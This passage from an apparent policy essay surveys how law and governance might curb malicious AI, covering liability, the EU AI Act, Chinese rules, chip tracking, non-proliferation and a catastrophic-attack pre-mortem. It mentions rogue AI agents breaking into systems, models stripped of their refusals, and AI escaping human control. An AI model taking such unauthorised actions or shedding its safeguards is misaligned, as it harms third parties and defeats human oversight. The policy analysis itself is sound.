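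The draft is also broader because it drops a condition in the state laws, which count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident. This matters for malicious AI, which often does harm through many smaller incidents. A hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would cost $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion threshold, but no single fraud would reach it.

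California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they protect their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how bills of this type moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, on published safety frameworks of this sort. These frameworks help outsiders judge whether developers who care about their reputation keep their promises, but a malicious builder will not publish one.

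Each company favours rules that suit its business. 高 reports that OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace the various state laws, and that Anthropic wants compulsory tests and would let the government block dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defence and prevent a few closed companies from dominating the market. Both arguments have some merit, but Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, and the closed companies would gain customers if the models disappeared.

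### Making developers pay for damage

Liability gives developers a financial reason to take precautions, including ones no regulator thought of, because they would have to compensate the victims of a dangerous release. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the way to attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but notes that the proposal it examined had not turned this principle into a workable standard.

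The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would be an obvious case. The Act fits misaligned AI much better than malicious AI, because a criminal who removes a model's safeguards and sends it to attack a hospital intends the harm. To hold the original developer responsible for that attack, a court would probably need a rule about careless release. The court could then ask whether the developer had retrained its own model as an attacker would before publishing the weights, and what it did with the results.

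Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds the developer's wealth. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent it. A company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, since an insurer with more to lose would require precautions or charge more without them. It would not help with a foreign developer whose assets a court cannot seize, or with an anonymous group that publishes a copy of a model with its safeguards removed.

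### Europe and China

The European Union has gone further than the United States in imposing duties by law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, including under attack, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

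Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues worried in 2025 that Europe might end up with a two-tier system, in which regulators examined closed models strictly and hardly looked at open-weight models of similar ability. Anthropic, for example, had warned that its Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek had published, with few restrictions, an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure danger, but the contrast shows why each company should not set its own standard. The act's exception for systemic risk partly answers their worry. However, as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may eventually need fewer calculations than the act's threshold of 10^25.

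The act hardly applies to people who convert a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Retraining a model with a trillion weights on 300 million tokens would take about 2 × 10^21 calculations, by the rule of thumb given earlier. If the original training took 10^25, that is less than a thousandth of the threshold. The threshold sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals. Other laws apply only once that person does something criminal.

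China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content. The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore do much to control what a chatbot tells people in China but little to control what foreigners do with model weights that a Chinese company has published.

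China could change this more easily than anyone else, since its companies publish the leading open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government, to protect its strategic interests, might come to disapprove of open release. If it did, people building malicious AI anywhere in the world would in future have weaker models to convert, though existing models would stay in circulation. American negotiators therefore have good reason to raise the subject with China, even if the two governments agree on little else.

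### Hosts and computing providers

A developer may train its model to refuse to help criminals, but a website may still distribute a copy with those refusals removed. The law could require large hosting sites to test popular models for missing refusals, restrict the worst ones to verified researchers, and remove copies that their sellers promote for crime. European law already requires hosts to act on reported illegal content, but a model without refusals is not in itself illegal, and researchers use such models too, as the experiments described earlier show. Removing a model from the main sites would make it harder for impulsive or unskilled people to get, though a determined person could still find it elsewhere.

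Computing providers can see more, because a large model needs expensive hardware and a criminal who rents it has to pay somebody. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Such a rule would help providers catch some builders who train from scratch. They would be much less likely to notice someone running a downloaded model for a day, because many honest customers do the same. Criminals who hijack another company's account would also pass an identity check, since the account belongs to an honest customer. Providers would therefore need to look for unusual use as well as false names.

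### The case for non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine several of these controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that advanced AI could let terrorists release new diseases or disable vital infrastructure, that some would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. They say governments should keep the most dangerous systems away from such people, as they do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They think rival states can cooperate on this because terrorists threaten them all.

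Their plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them away from smugglers. Governments would license sales, require dealers to report resales and send inspectors to check chips' locations against the records. Manufacturers could also build in features that confirm a chip's location and disable it if someone moves it without permission. Information security means protecting model weights from spies, thieves and dishonest employees, and not publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. AI safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from helping an attacker, backed by identity checks on customers who want access to dangerous knowledge.

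The three pillars correspond fairly well to the ways people obtain harmful systems. Nobody can train a large model from scratch without chips. Securing the weights keeps thieves from stealing a model and converting it to harmful use, and safeguards make it harder for customers to misuse a closed model. The plan is strongest if it starts before a dangerous model's weights become public, because after that only the hardware pillar still applies.

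Chip tracking has the most practical evidence against it so far. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it. If sellers and regulators can lose track of chips in large commercial shipments, they will find it even harder to follow a handful. The case also supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's call for better records and inspections, since existing controls relied heavily on sellers knowing their customers.

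Toner accepts nearly all of their premises but rejects the conclusion, because falling costs would make a permanent ban ever more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks each pillar could still have a limited role. Toner also finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, and are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. They talk about terrorists because this sounds more respectable, so they appear to defend a lasting surveillance regime that they do not want.

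The two sides differ most over engineered diseases. A six-month delay helps a browser maker, but cleaning the air in most public buildings would take many years. A government facing a model that could help novices start a pandemic would therefore be under great pressure to extend a temporary control repeatedly. This is the best argument for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's position, and also where Toner's warning matters most. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a coming conflict between security officials, who find widely available AI intolerable, and people who find the likely controls almost as appalling. Leicht sees it beginning in the United States, where officials are considering limits on open models and intelligence agencies are gaining influence over AI policy.

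On balance, Toner's argument about permanent control is stronger, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that some delay is worth its drawbacks. A legislature could give each control an end date and tie any extension to particular defensive work, such as stockpiling respirators. Officials would then have to explain how they had used the time before asking for more.

### States as malicious builders

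A state can build malicious AI itself, and it has the money, chips and specialists that criminals lack. Domestic law offers little protection, since the state building the system also writes the law. Even the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Other governments have to rely on threats or agreements to restrain such a state.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain one another in large part through threats. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might fail to control, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its data centres over the internet, and bomb them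 as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that states are already in roughly this position, and propose that they make it more stable by agreeing on what provokes each response and building data centres far from cities.

For the threat to work, sabotage has to be very likely to succeed. Suppose a state values a decisive lead at 100 and would lose 20 if its rivals wrecked the project. If q is the chance that they detect and stop it in time, going ahead pays when

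100(1 − q) > 20q

which is true for any q below about 83%. Rivals would therefore have to stop more than five projects in six. The numbers are invented, but a large prize always makes weak deterrents useless, unless being caught costs far more than the project itself.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in a 2025 commentary for RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, when its progress is hard to observe. A state might therefore strike too late or attack a harmless project by mistake. The rival could also spread its training over many sites, keep spare copies of its weights underground, or respond to a bombed data centre by starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that rivals will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone approves,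 so it is better to agree on limits in advance. That is a good reason for governments to talk, but it does not make the threat of sabotage reliable.

The theory also covers only the race for the most powerful AI. A government that uses an ordinary model to break into foreign hospitals does not need a giant data centre, so threatening to destroy one would not deter it. The usual responses to state hacking, such as sanctions, indictments and retaliation in kind, still apply, but they all depend on identifying the culprit.

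Agreements are more likely to work when inspectors can count what is being limited. The United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles and let inspectors visit their bases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing it. For AI, states could probably verify a limit on the number or size of data centres for the largest models, because these use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy of a model, or that it uses its hacking tools only for defence.

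Chips might eventually keep trustworthy records of how people use them. Toner thinks such features would do little against terrorists but could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, if engineers can make them work. Inspectors would want to confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without learning what the model was for. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips, although both have skilled people who would try to do so.

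Some cooperation needs no verification, because neither side gains by cheating. If China warned the United States that a terrorist group was using a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards to plan an attack, the Americans could act on the warning without trusting China about anything else. The two countries' presidents already made a narrow declaration in November 2024, agreeing that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

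### How mistakes could combine

For the Belfer Center's October 2026 pre-mortem, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their colleagues imagined a disaster and looked for the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, throughout a model's life, that would have made it possible. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that recent break-ins by rogue AI agents had not prompted the work, although they had made the public and policymakers take the subject more seriously (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The aim was to prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards to prevent a repeat.

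Milder versions of each of these errors have already occurred, so serious ones are easy to imagine. A developer might test only whether its model refuses harmful requests, and publish the weights without finding out what the model can do without those refusals. A hosting site might then distribute a copy with the refusals removed, which thousands of people download. If the government has exempted open-weight models from review, no official will have examined either version. Each of the three could reasonably have expected another to catch the problem, and any of them could have made an attack harder.

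Governments may also be measuring the wrong thing. The American testing agreements cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, so a plot involving knives or vehicles would fall outside them. Hadley points out that there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

The pre-mortem ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. Casper defines such an attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some frontier AI laws. He told the Gazette that the likely forms are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He expects the cause to be either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

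Casper's forecast about the type of model is useful mainly because it excludes an attack that relies on a well-safeguarded closed model. But almost any safeguard that failed will look poor after a disaster, so a fair test would require somebody to rate the leading models' safeguards before an attack. Casper's expectation about open-weight models is easier to check and fits how malicious builders already work.

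The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* traces the origins of modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867, along with faster printing and the telegraph. This history partly contradicts the sceptics described earlier, who expect terrorists to keep to cheap, familiar tools. Dynamite was new, but it was cheap, portable and easy to use, and a model stripped of its safeguards could become so too.

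The definition of a major attack may also miss the more likely kind of harm, which is many small attacks. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 30 plots and 70 deaths, or about two deaths per plot. Those totals could double several times without including a major attack. A government that waits for a major attack before regulating open-weight models or paying hospitals to prepare might wait through hundreds of deaths.
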